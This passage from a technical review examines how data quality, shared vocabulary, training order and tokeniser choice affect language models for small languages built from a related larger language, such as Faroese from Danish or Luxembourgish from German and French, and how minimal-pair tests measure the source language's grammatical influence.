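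The team trained a specialised identifier that can give several labels. It chose no valid language for 1.4% of the sentences, compared with 2.8% for GlotLID, a general identifier that covers about 2,000 languages. So a specialised tool is worth using where one exists.

GlotLID also sorted FineWeb-2 by language, and FineWeb-2 is the source of the Faroese text in Kunz and colleagues' experiments. An earlier study of Nordic languages found that language identifiers tend to group Faroese with Icelandic. Any Icelandic in the Faroese text could make Icelandic look like a better source language than it is.

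### Why a good score can still mean a bad corpus

Test sets often hold similar amounts of each language, but the web doesn't. Suppose an identifier finds 95% of the target-language sentences and wrongly accepts 2% of the sister language's. On a test with a million sentences of each, it keeps 950,000 correct sentences and 20,000 wrong ones, so 98% of its output is in the target language. If the web holds a million target-language sentences and 50 million sister-language ones, it keeps the same 950,000 correct sentences but a million wrong ones, so less than half of its output is in the target language.

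An error rate of 2% is realistic. OpenLID-v3 labeled about 2% of the non-Danish sentences in the Scandinavian test as Danish. Fedorova and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a language identifier had a median score of 98% on test data, but the web corpora it produced had a median precision of 5%.

The language of web text is also harder to identify than that of the clean sentences in most tests. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues recruited speakers to label web text in 109 language varieties. GlotLID's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on this web text. The two tests cover different languages, so the switch to web text does not explain all of the drop. Some lines also have two acceptable labels, such as Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, and an identifier can match only one of them.

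The best-known audit of such collections, *Quality at a Glance*, dates from 2021. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora in five web collections. Fifteen corpora had no usable text, and less than half of the text was usable in 87.

In mC4, one of the five collections, an average of 16% of lines were in the wrong language when every language counted equally. Weighted by corpus size, the average was 2.3%, because the largest languages had almost no such lines. The wrong language was often a larger, related one. These rates don't apply to newer collections, but an overall average can still hide problems in a small language.

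### Wrong pairs and translated text

Developers who train a model to translate also need sentence pairs that match in meaning. Mining software turns sentences into lists of numbers and pairs those with similar numbers, so it can pair sentences that are similar but mean different things. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Each sentence was in the right language, but a model could learn a false translation from the pair. In the WikiMatrix samples, an average of 68% of pairs didn't match, while only 6% included a sentence in the wrong language.

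A low share of foreign text is therefore not enough to make WikiMatrix a good source of Luxembourgish translations. Philippy and colleagues removed the non-Luxembourgish segments from three of their four collections and found that many of the remaining pairs were only weakly related. The pairing doesn't matter for continued pre-training on the Luxembourgish side alone.

A better method uses articles from RTL, a Luxembourg broadcaster that publishes in Luxembourgish, French and English. The three versions are on separate websites, and many articles have no counterpart. The researchers first matched articles by meaning, allowing at most three days between publication dates, and then matched sentences within them. General mining software had failed on the same material because it didn't use this information about the sites.

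Another way to get pairs is *pivot translation*, which connects two languages through a third. Bolgov (2026), in *Script Correction and Synthetic Pivoting*, used it for English and Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. Bolgov machine-translated the Russian side of 1.4 million Russian–Chuvash pairs into English and left the Chuvash side unchanged. The resulting model scored 35.8 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 34.4 for a model trained on existing English–Chuvash and Russian–Chuvash pairs.

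Russian isn't related to Chuvash, so this experiment can't show what a sister language would contribute. But it does show which direction is safer for pivot translation. Mistakes by the Russian–English translator can make a pair misleading, but they can't add incorrect Chuvash to the training text.

If a developer instead machine-translates Russian text into Chuvash, the new Chuvash sentences may be *translationese*, text that follows the patterns of the source language. A language identifier will usually accept them because the words are Chuvash. Developers have ways to reduce translationese, but using human-written text on the target side avoids most of it. Translating from a sister language can also bring in the larger country's subject matter. Luxembourgish text translated from German news would be mostly about Germany.

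### Which language to write instructions in

MURI, an automatic method for creating instruction data in many languages, starts with real text in the target language and translates it into English. A model then writes an instruction that the text would answer, and software translates the instruction back into the target language. In Luxembourgish, these instructions were often clumsy or imprecise.

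For *LuxInstruct* (2025), Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini select passages from Luxembourgish Wikipedia to use as answers and write matching instructions in English. The model also translated some of the instructions into French and German. The answers stayed in the original human-written Luxembourgish, so the model had to understand the language but not write it.

To compare instruction languages, they gave Google's Gemma 3 models four or eight examples of instructions with Luxembourgish answers. The models then answered 50 new Luxembourgish instructions. Three other AI models rated the answers, with these results for fluency out of 100:

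| Language of the example instructions | 12B model, 4 examples | 12B model, 8 examples | 27B model, 4 examples | 27B model, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 59.4 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| German | 60.4 | 60.8 | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| French | 60.7 | 61.9 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| English | 61.8 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 79.9 |

English was best throughout. German and French beat Luxembourgish in three of the four set-ups, but the gaps were mostly small. GPT-4.5 translated the Luxembourgish instructions, so the result doesn't show that instructions written by Luxembourgish speakers would do worse.

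In a separate test, the team fine-tuned six models and measured how closely their internal representations of Luxembourgish matched those of English, French and German. English and French instructions produced the closest match, while German ones often did worse than Luxembourgish ones. These results give no reason to prefer instructions in German, the closest relative of the three, though a closer match doesn't necessarily mean better Luxembourgish.

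Training on a small, reliable source can also work better than a standard method. In their 2026 synthesis, Philippy and colleagues describe work on sorting Luxembourgish texts by topic. The usual approach first trains a model to determine whether one sentence follows from another. Training it instead to recognise synonyms and translations from a Luxembourgish dictionary worked better, even when the usual approach used Luxembourgish training examples. They suggest that determining what follows from a sentence is too hard for a model with limited ability in the language.

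### Checking sentences, then words

The first check is to run a language identifier on every sentence, since a page labeled as the target language can still contain passages in another. The identifier should cover the target language and all its close relatives, in every script they use. Short sentences need a higher confidence threshold. *LuxBorrow* (Hosseini-Kivanani and Philippy, 2026) required a confidence of 0.5 for long Luxembourgish sentences and up to 0.8 for short ones.

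Requiring two language identifiers to agree removes more foreign text but also discards good text. Combining OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID raised precision on the languages of Italy from 96.5% to 98.5% but removed 45% of the Venetian samples. The two tools never agreed on texts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users. Setting disputed sentences aside for a speaker to read is better than deleting them all.

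The next check looks for foreign words inside the sentences that passed. The usual measure is the *code-mixing index*:

index = 100 × (1 − words in the most frequent language ÷ all words).

In a 20-word Luxembourgish sentence with three French words, 17 words are in the most frequent language, so the index is 100 × (1 − 17/20) = 15. A sentence entirely in one language scores 0, even if that language is German, so the sentence check has to come first.

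The index is much less useful when the languages share many words. Suppose six of the 17 Luxembourgish words are spelled the same in German. If the software counts those six as German, only 11 words remain in the most frequent language, and the index for the same sentence rises to 45.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) avoided such jumps by assigning uncertain words to the corpus's main language. That would bring this example back to 15, but the rule can also hide German words that don't belong in the sentence. The index also can't detect foreign grammar, such as the Danish-style *vit er* in Faroese.

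For closely related languages, a list of common words that exist in the relative but not in the target is more useful. One example is Danish *ikke* for Faroese *ikki* ("not"). Counting these words will miss many problems, but each match is good evidence of foreign text, a quotation or a borrowing.

### Having speakers read a sample

No automatic check can replace a native speaker, preferably one who also knows the larger related language well. This speaker should see each sentence in its context, as the *CommonLID* volunteers did, and label it as target language, another language, valid in both, mixed, or not real language. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend adding categories for unnatural text and for the wrong dialect, which their own audit lacked.

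Reading 100 random lines is enough to identify a corpus as bad as CCMatrix, but not to show that a corpus is clean. If all 100 lines are in the target language, the true share of foreign lines could still be about 3%, which would be nearly 3 million words in a corpus the size of the Faroese one. If 300 lines are all in the target language, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Measuring a share of around 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 lines.

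The sample should cover each website or collection separately, because one bad source is easy to miss among good ones. Readers should also look at the text that the filters rejected. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered a noisy Lingala corpus, the share in the right language rose from 8% to 80%, but the filtering also removed half of the good sentences.

### Mixing that belongs in the language

Text in the target language can legitimately include foreign words. Hosseini-Kivanani and Philippy studied 259,305 Luxembourgish news articles that RTL published between 1999 and 2025. About 77% also contained French, German or English. The mixing was mostly light, with an average mixing index of 5.25, and professional editors had approved it.

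A strict filter would remove much of this normal writing. Issam and colleagues removed every sentence with an index above 5, because their bilingual training experiment needed the two languages to be as separate as possible. Under that rule, one foreign word is enough to exclude a sentence of fewer than 20 words.

Linguists distinguish borrowing, in which a foreign word has become part of the language, from code-switching, in which a speaker briefly switches languages. *Malentendu* ("misunderstanding") is a borrowing because it comes from French but behaves like an ordinary Luxembourgish noun. A Luxembourgish sentence that contains the French clause *ça n'a rien à voir* ("that has nothing to do with it") is an example of code-switching.

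Borrowed words can be hard to tell from native ones. *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (2026) explains that Luxembourgish often adapts the spelling and endings of borrowed words, so they can look native. French *pompier* ("firefighter"), for example, has become *Pompjee*. Similar words in German and Luxembourgish may also come from a shared ancestor, so Hosseini-Kivanani and Philippy removed words from their list of German loans if the German word went back to Old High German.

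Borrowings should stay in the training text, since a model trained without them would write Luxembourgish that nobody uses. How much code-switching to keep depends on the model's purpose. A chatbot for everyday use needs to handle it, while a tool for drafting official letters may need little of it. Philippy and colleagues kept natural switches in the *LuxInstruct* answers for authenticity. A German cookie notice on a Luxembourgish page can be removed.

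A developer who keeps some mixed-language text should record how much French, German and English remains. If the finished model switches languages far more often than its training text does, that text is unlikely to be the only cause.

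## How source-language words and grammar persist through training

A model trained first on Danish and then on Faroese could still write Danish words and follow Danish grammar, even if the Faroese training text contained no Danish sentences, because Faroese training starts from the weights learned from Danish. How much of the Danish persists depends on which words the languages share, the order of training, and the amount of Faroese text.

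### One cognate and one false friend

*Winter* means the same in Dutch and English. *Brand* is spelled the same in both languages but means "fire" in Dutch, which makes it a false friend. If a developer trains a model on Dutch and then on a little English, each of these words has one embedding for both languages, because the tokeniser uses only spelling.

The model first trains on Dutch, which gives *winter* an embedding suited to contexts about seasons and *brand* (Dutch for "fire") one suited to contexts about smoke and firefighters. The inner layers also learn Dutch patterns, such as where verbs go. Those layers process embeddings rather than spellings, so what they learned about *winter* also applies when the word appears in English.

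When training moves to English text, sentences about cold weather fit the existing embedding of *winter*, which needs little correction. Sentences about brands of soap do not fit the embedding of *brand*, and each one pushes the model towards the English meaning. After enough of these sentences, the model can use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart, but after only a few it may still interpret the English word partly as "fire".

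Grammar works in a similar way. Training weakens a Dutch grammatical pattern only where the English text contradicts it, so common patterns are corrected much more than rare ones. Researchers have tested several parts of this account, though rarely on sister languages.

### False friends became easier to predict

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) varied which Dutch and English words share an embedding. They trained small models on 300 million tokens of Dutch followed by 100 million of English, and went through this sequence twice. Among words spelled the same in both languages, they identified 2,806 with the same meaning and 511 false friends. They then built four vocabularies.

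| Words that share an embedding | Cognates easier to predict than control words? | False friends easier to predict than control words? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognates and false friends | Yes | Yes |
| Cognates only | Yes | No |
| False friends only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The test used 22 English sentences that could continue with a cognate such as *winter* or a control word such as *prison*. It also used 32 Dutch sentences that could continue with a false friend such as *brand* or a control word such as *kogel* ("bullet"). The preceding words gave few clues about which word would come next.

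Whenever false friends shared an embedding, they were easier for the models to predict than the controls. The team had expected them to be harder. People who speak both languages read false friends more slowly than other words or at the same speed.

The likely reason is frequency. A shared embedding is trained on text from both languages, so English sentences about soap brands make the model more likely to predict *brand* in Dutch. When the team accounted for each word's frequency in English, the estimated advantage fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The test used only 32 sentences, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

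False friends could still cause errors despite this result, because the test measured the probability the model assigned to a word, not which meaning the model gave the word. A model that assigns a word too high a probability because it is common in the other language may also write it where it doesn't belong. The false-friend sentences were also in Dutch, which supplied three quarters of the training text, whereas a developer of a Faroese model would worry about the larger language distorting the smaller one.

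Much larger models still confuse meanings. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) tested them on words that look or sound alike in Arabic and Hebrew, which are related. Qwen3.6-Plus was the best at sorting such words into types, but it usually labeled the false friends it got wrong as true cognates. In another task, models judged whether an Arabic sentence, a Hebrew sentence or both used a word correctly. With ordinary spelling, when Gemma-4-31B-IT got a false friend wrong, it mostly accepted both sentences.

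### Why developers still want shared words

Keeping the two vocabularies apart would prevent such confusion but would also lose most of the benefit of the source language. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained small models on English and one other language, and varied which word pieces the two languages shared. They ranked the shared pieces by how similar their meanings were in the two languages and split the list in half. They then taught the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in the other language, where guessing would score about 33%.

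| Pieces shared with English | Spanish (%) | German (%) | Arabic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 35.0 | 32.9 |
| Half with the least similar meanings | 74.6 | 69.3 | 49.4 |
| Half with the most similar meanings | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| All | 74.6 | 69.4 | 61.3 |

For Spanish and German, even the pieces with the least similar meanings were enough for this task. These pieces also made up far more of the text than the others, up to 80%, so the model had more connections between the languages.

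Sharing sometimes pulled unrelated meanings together. When English shared only the pieces least similar in meaning with Arabic, Chinese, Turkish or Swahili, the model's representations of those pieces matched across the languages better than its representations of pieces with the same meaning. This did not happen with Spanish or German. Kallini and colleagues suggest this is because languages closer to English give the model more clues from context.

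In *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages*, Patil, Talukdar and Sarawagi (2022) ran a similar test on the closely related languages Hindi and Marathi. They trained BERT-type models on both languages, taught them tasks in Hindi and tested them in Marathi. To remove the overlap, they changed the character codes of the Hindi text so that no piece matched a Marathi one. The table gives the resulting drop in Marathi scores, in percentage points.

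| Task | With 20,000 Marathi documents | With 110,000 Marathi documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 41.6 | 12.2 |
| Classifying texts | 41.3 | 2.7 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Shared words mattered most when Marathi text was scarce, as is usual for a small language. Performance at labelling parts of speech fell much less. The team's explanation is that this task depends mainly on sentence structure, which is similar in Hindi and Marathi.

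The team also designed a tokeniser that favours pieces found in both languages. An ordinary tokeniser might choose *versity* because it is common in English, whereas this one would choose *Universit*, which also occurs in German, Dutch and West Frisian. Across nine languages that the team treated as low-resource, the average score for classifying texts rose from 65.5% to 68.0%. But these models don't generate text, so the experiment can't show whether sharing more pieces would put more Hindi words into Marathi text.

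### Grammar also depended on shared words

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn a grammar rule in one language and apply it in another. Their paper, *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, uses the example "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". The verb has to match the subject, *dogs*, rather than the closer noun, *donkey*. A model trained only on simple sentences such as "Dogs play" can't learn from them whether verbs match the subject or the nearest noun.

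Researchers first trained models on English, German, Russian or Japanese. For half of the models, the source text included sentences with nouns between the subject and verb. For the other half, it contained only simple sentences. The researchers then trained all the models on simple English sentences. If the first group did better on English sentences with nouns between the subject and verb, the improvement must have come from the source text.

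The table shows that group's advantage in percentage points. In the English-to-English case, the researchers could give the same word two embeddings, one for each stage.

| First training language | All common pieces shared | 1,000 pieces shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

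Without shared pieces, no gain was clearly different from zero, even from English to English, where the grammar was identical. The model hardly used that grammar once every word had a new embedding. A thousand shared pieces were enough to restore the gain. They included so many common words that they covered between 49% and 60% of the English text.

The effects were small. With full sharing, the best model scored 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and only the English and German gains were statistically clear. On a second test with just 130 natural sentence pairs, only English showed a clear gain, and the German models did slightly worse after seeing the helpful sentences.

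The researchers also froze the inner layers during the second stage, so only the embeddings could adapt. De Vries and colleagues did much the same for Gronings, but most projects adjust every weight. Patil and colleagues also adjusted every weight, which may be one reason their models could still label Marathi parts of speech fairly well without shared words. Shared vocabulary is clearly an important way for grammar to carry over, but it may not be the only one.

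### Giving the source language a head start

The longer a model trains on the source language before training on the target, the more established the patterns it learned from the source may become. Issam and colleagues tested this with English as the target and 15 source languages, from German, Spanish and French to Korean, Turkish and Japanese.

Each model had 12 layers and trained for 64,000 steps. The team added English to the training data at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000. From then on, they trained the model on both languages so it would not forget the first. For comparison, they trained English-only models for the same number of steps with the same tokenisers.

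They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs. Instead of comparing only total scores, they counted gains and losses separately:

positive transfer = pairs that only the bilingual model gets right ÷ all pairs

negative transfer = pairs that only the English-only model gets right ÷ all pairs

Suppose the bilingual and English-only models both get 770 of 1,000 pairs right, but each gets 50 right that the other gets wrong. Their accuracy is the same, but positive and negative transfer are both 5%. Two English-only models would also disagree on some pairs, so part of each rate is due to chance. Comparing rates between source languages is therefore safer than relying on any single rate.

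On English sentences alone, the source language made little difference at first. When models trained longer on the source language before English, languages whose sentence structure differs more from English did more harm. The correlation between that difference and negative transfer strengthened from 0.37, which could be chance, to 0.74.

The effects were much larger when the team put a source-language translation before each English pair. This technique, called priming, activates the source language just before the model judges the English. The team added up the extra transfer that the translations caused across all 15 languages.

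| Step at which English began | Extra positive transfer | Extra negative transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.032 | 1.138 |
| 16,000 | 1.163 | Not given |
| 48,000 | 1.140 | 1.597 |

Averaged over the 15 languages, the extra negative transfer rose from about 7.6% of pairs to 10.6%. Positive transfer peaked at the 16,000-step start and then fell slightly. Issam and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough English to use what the languages share, but that source-language patterns can cause harm even when it has less.

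A later start also means less English training, which could explain some of the harm. To separate the effects of order and amount, the team trained models on the same amounts of each language but mixed the languages from the beginning. Positive and negative transfer both fell, and negative transfer fell more, so the order of training matters as well as the amount of text. This is a reason to consider mixing the languages from the start, although Kunz and colleagues kept them apart because mixed training may lead to output that mixes languages.

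The words in the translation mattered too. A source-language sentence with the right structure but different words helped barely more than an unrelated sentence. When the team rewrote seven languages in Latin letters, positive transfer rose. Negative transfer also rose on average, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Where the source language takes effect

Issam and colleagues also looked inside the models. The main components of these models are attention, which brings in information from earlier words, and feed-forward units, which then process each position separately. The team selected the top 5% of units by how much more strongly they responded to acceptable sentences than to unacceptable ones. Switching these off lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units.

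They then switched off the attention and feed-forward units separately, with and without a translation before the English. Removing the attention units took away helpful information when the source language was similar to English, but reduced the harm when it was very different. The correlation with distance was −0.73 for the longest head start. The feed-forward units showed no significant pattern.

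The translation mattered most in the later layers. After the sixth layer, languages such as German and French were increasingly helpful, while Japanese and Korean were increasingly harmful.

Issam and colleagues conclude that attention drives the influence of one language on another. Their experiment supports this only when the model's input includes source-language text, such as a request to translate from Danish into Faroese. It doesn't show where the model stores Danish patterns that appear when the whole conversation is in Faroese.

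### What remains after the source text stops

Most projects eventually train on the target language alone. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*. They paired English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish and Greek, and for each pair they trained some small models that started with English and others that started with the other language. Halfway through training, half of the models switched completely to the second language, while the rest continued with both.

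Researchers tested whether showing a model a sentence structure in one language made the same structure more likely in the other. For example, "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" and "The cook shows the boxer a hat" mean the same thing, and Dutch has a similar choice. If a Dutch sentence with the first structure makes the first English version more likely, the model is probably using some of the same grammar for both languages.

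In an English–Dutch model, this effect became stable about 600 steps, or 4.9 million tokens, after the second language appeared. Models that switched completely to the second language soon became much worse at predicting their first. Yet the Dutch and Spanish models still showed the effect at the end of training. It was less reliable for Polish and Greek.

A model can lose much of its ability in the source language and still use some of its grammar. A developer who finds that a Faroese model has become bad at Danish therefore can't conclude that the Danish influence is gone. However, the test used structures that are correct in both languages, so it shows that shared grammar can last but not that a model keeps source-language grammar that is wrong in the target language.

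A model trained on the Dutch text got better at English before its English training began, so the text may also have contained some English. This could make a grammar look shared when the model was just trained on both languages together.

### Similar languages interfere less but are easier to mix

In the controlled experiments, languages close to English helped more and did less grammatical harm than distant ones. We cannot yet infer from this what happens between sister languages such as Danish and Faroese, because even the closest pairs tested, German–English and Dutch–English, are much further apart than Spanish and Galician. The models were also small, with roughly 100 million parameters.

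English is also an awkward target for this purpose. It has few word endings, so there is little chance to observe errors like *vit er*. Issam and colleagues and Arnett and colleagues both found stronger effects when English was the target than when it was the other language. The effects could therefore be weaker in Faroese, or take other forms.

Still, a model built from a sister language should make fewer grammar errors, because fewer of the source's rules differ from the target's. Suppose a test covers 100 rules, and a distant source differs from the target on 40 of them while a sister language differs on 5. If the model keeps the source's rule in a fifth of those cases, it gets 8 rules wrong with the distant source and 1 with the sister language.

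But a model might find it harder to stop using a sister language's rules where the two languages differ, because the text around each error is familiar. If the languages differ on five rules and the model keeps the sister language's version of three, it still makes only three errors, and its average score looks good. Testing the five rules separately would reveal the problem. The small gap between Danish and Icelandic on Faroese agreement fits this explanation, but that gap is based on only a few sentence pairs.

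Mixing languages in output is a different problem. The model chooses one word at a time from many candidates. Danish *ikke* and Faroese *ikki* both mean "not" and often appear in similar contexts, so either may be a strong candidate for the same place, while a Japanese word rarely would be.

If the model has a 1% chance of choosing a source-language word at each step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 words. That word then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. Since source-language text can influence what follows, as in the priming experiments, one source-language word may make another more likely.

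*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined this choice in Qwen3-8B, a multilingual model, at points where a token (a word or part of a word) from another language was among the likely candidates. The wrong-language token was the top choice 56.7% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. The model therefore had a suitable word available but often ranked it too low. These tests used languages in non-Latin scripts, where words from different languages are usually easy to tell apart, so they don't show how often sister languages mix.

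Some evidence suggests that similar languages mix more, but it is uneven. In *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) checked which languages models mixed against several measures of language similarity. Mixing was strongly related to similarity in how languages express meaning. In a separate task, reconstructing text from its numerical representation, training on one language family or script led to more confusion than training on a varied set.

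But the large models in that study mixed languages less when writing French, Spanish, German or Italian than when writing Japanese, Korean or Hindi. All four European languages have plenty of training text, which may matter more than having close relatives. None of these models was built from a sister language. The Faroese summaries that drifted into other Scandinavian languages are more direct evidence, although the team attributed the drift to having too few fine-tuning examples.

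*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how well a source language helped with tasks and how often the output was in the wrong language. Developers therefore need to measure the two separately. Training on a source language can help a model understand the target language well and still leave it likely to produce source-language words.

### Replacing the tokeniser

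A model with a new tokeniser usually keeps its link to the source language, because developers take the starting values of the new text pieces from the old model and keep its inner layers.

*Efficient Low-Resource Language Models Using Tokenizer Transfer* (Gren and Kurfalı, 2026) compares two ways to set those starting values. Both methods keep the old embeddings of shared pieces, including false friends, as the Galician team did, but they handle new pieces differently.

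Fast Vocabulary Transfer (FVT) splits each new piece with the old tokeniser and averages the parts:

new embedding = sum of the old parts' embeddings ÷ number of parts

If a Swedish tokeniser cuts a Danish word into two pieces, the Danish word starts halfway between them, whatever those pieces mean in Swedish.

The second method, Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP), uses a small model trained on the target language. It describes each new piece as a mixture of a few shared pieces in that model, then combines the source model's embeddings for those pieces in the same proportions. In an invented example, a Danish word for "boat" might be mostly "ship" with a little "sea".

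The researchers tested English, Swedish, Danish, Estonian, Turkish and Scottish Gaelic in all 30 combinations of source and target. Each source model had trained on about 100 megabytes of text in one language, and each target language had about 10 megabytes. Using single-language source models avoids a common problem with multilingual models, which may have already seen the target language.

The table gives medians across the 30 pairs. The prediction score is a form of perplexity adjusted for text length (lower is better). The agreement test uses minimal pairs.

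| Model | Prediction score | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 4.327 | 71.1 |
| Small model trained only on the target | 1.771 | 79.3 |
| Source model, old tokeniser, target training | 2.391 | 80.7 |
| FVT, no target training | 2.926 | 66.2 |
| OMP, no target training | 2.668 | 65.2 |
| FVT, target training | 1.693 | 85.2 |
| OMP, target training | 1.684 | 85.5 |

Replacing the tokeniser immediately improved prediction but made grammar worse until the model trained on target-language text. After 750 steps of that training, both methods beat the small target-only model and the source model with its old tokeniser. The two methods differed too little to matter. The new tokenisers split the same text into about half as many pieces.

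For Estonian, Turkish and Scottish Gaelic, the choice of source language hardly affected the final prediction score. But in the closest pair, Swedish and Danish, the Danish model built from Swedish with OMP scored 1.647, about 0.10 better than with the next-best source. So some of what the model learned from Swedish survived the change of tokeniser. That could include Swedish usage that is wrong in Danish, but a prediction score doesn't separate such errors from useful knowledge.

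Gren and Kurfalı ran most set-ups only once, using small models and artificially limited data for languages that mostly have much more data available. They dropped Greek and Arabic after early trials in which up to 90% of the tokens were unknown, so the methods may fail when the scripts differ. They also didn't test the text the models generate. Their results support replacing the tokeniser to improve predictions when there is little text, but not to remove the source language's words.

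## Testing grammar with paired sentences

A test can detect source-language grammar that a prediction score misses only if it covers meanings that the two languages express differently. For example, English speakers say "I play the cello", while French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, in which *du* combines *de* ("of") and *le* ("the"). *Je joue le violoncelle* is a *calque*, a word-for-word copy of the English structure. A language identifier won't catch it because all its words are French.

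### Building a pair

The two French sentences form a minimal pair, and a developer can build others in the same way. The developer writes a sentence that expresses a meaning in the usual way for the target language, then writes a second sentence, the copy, that puts target-language words into the source language's structure. Everything else should stay the same. Native speakers then judge both sentences without knowing which is the copy. Some copies are merely unusual and others are acceptable, and the developer removes the acceptable ones from the test. The model fails a pair if it gives the copy a higher probability than the first sentence.

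The comparison is only fair if both sentences mean the same thing. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why with a formula:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the sentence, m is the message, and g records whether the speaker expresses the message grammatically. The sum runs over all possible messages and both values of g. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it breaks a rule or because people rarely have a reason to say it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. For the same reason, no fixed probability threshold can separate correct sentences from wrong ones.

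When a model is asked which of two sentences is correct, its answer can depend on the layout of the question. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, showing each pair in both orders. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs. They almost always chose by position, such as the option labelled A, whichever sentence was there.

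### From two probabilities to a failure rate

Raw probabilities favour short sentences and common words. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, give the example of "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable although "yak" is much rarer. The correction that worked best for them was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(S) = (log p(S) − log p_uni(S)) / |S|

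S is the sentence, and |S| is its number of tokens. To get p(S), the developer multiplies the probabilities the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. To get p_uni(S), the developer multiplies the tokens' overall frequencies. The score therefore measures, on average per token, how much more probable the sentence is than it would be based on token frequencies alone.

The numbers below are invented.

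| | *Je joue du violoncelle* | *Je joue le violoncelle* |
|---|---|---|
| log p(S) | −21.0 | −20.5 |
| log p_uni(S) | −37.0 | −36.0 |
| Tokens | 5 | 5 |
| SLOR | (−21.0 + 37.0) ÷ 5 = 3.2 | (−20.5 + 36.0) ÷ 5 = 3.1 |

The copy has the higher raw probability, partly because *le* is a more common word than *du*. SLOR allows for that and puts the native sentence ahead by 0.1, so the model passes. For a whole test,

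failure rate = pairs in which the copy has the higher SLOR ÷ all pairs.

A model that fails 90 of 300 pairs has a failure rate of 30%. Guessing would give 50%.

SLOR may correct too much for frequency and length. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) compared it with human ratings of 1,450 English sentences and found both adjustments too strong. Larger models needed less adjustment for frequency than smaller ones. In the French example, halving the frequency term would make the two sentences tie. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that PenLP, a score that adjusts for length, suits newer models better. A developer should therefore check that a narrow result holds under more than one score before relying on it.

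### An English accent in Spanish and Greek

*Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2022) applied a looser version of this method to multilingual BERT, a model trained on more English than any other language. The study used structures where speakers have a choice. Spanish speakers can say *Yo volveré* ("I will return") or just *Volveré*, whereas English needs the pronoun. Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb, whereas English nearly always puts it first. A model with an English accent would make no outright errors here but would favour the English-like option too strongly.

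The team used natural sentences from grammatically annotated collections, because adding or removing a pronoun by hand can make a sentence awkward. They found 283 Spanish sentences with a pronoun and 2,656 without, and 1,446 Greek sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. For each model they calculated

r = average score of the English-like sentences ÷ average score of the others.

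BERT-type models don't provide a standard probability for a whole sentence, so the team scored one key word in each sentence, such as the main verb in Spanish.

The sentences weren't matched in meaning, so r isn't very informative by itself. The team compared multilingual BERT with BETO, trained only on Spanish, and GreekBERT, trained only on Greek. In both languages r was significantly higher for multilingual BERT.

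This result is consistent with influence from English but doesn't establish it. The single-language models had also learned from different text, and multilingual BERT's training data may have included more Spanish and Greek translated from English. Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge both explanations. Their method also needs a good model trained only on the target language, which a language like Faroese doesn't have.

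### What an agreement test leaves out

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) provides developers with 128,321 automatically built grammar pairs in 101 languages, including the Faroese agreement pairs that Kunz and colleagues used. The software takes a real sentence from an annotated collection, finds the subject and verb, and swaps the verb for another of its forms, as in "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". Before making the swap, it checks that the language requires agreement. In Turkish, for instance, 84% of plural subjects placed before the verb had a singular verb, so treating the singular as an error would penalise correct Turkish.

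The wrong sentence in each of these pairs uses another form of the same verb, regardless of the source language's grammar. Sometimes this matches a source-language pattern by chance, as when Faroese *eru* becomes *er*. But agreement pairs can't test the *du* in *Je joue du violoncelle*, so a model could pass every French pair in MultiBLiMP and still write *Je joue le violoncelle*.

The test is also easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) points out that single-language models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% across European languages. When most models score that high, differences between source languages have little room to appear.

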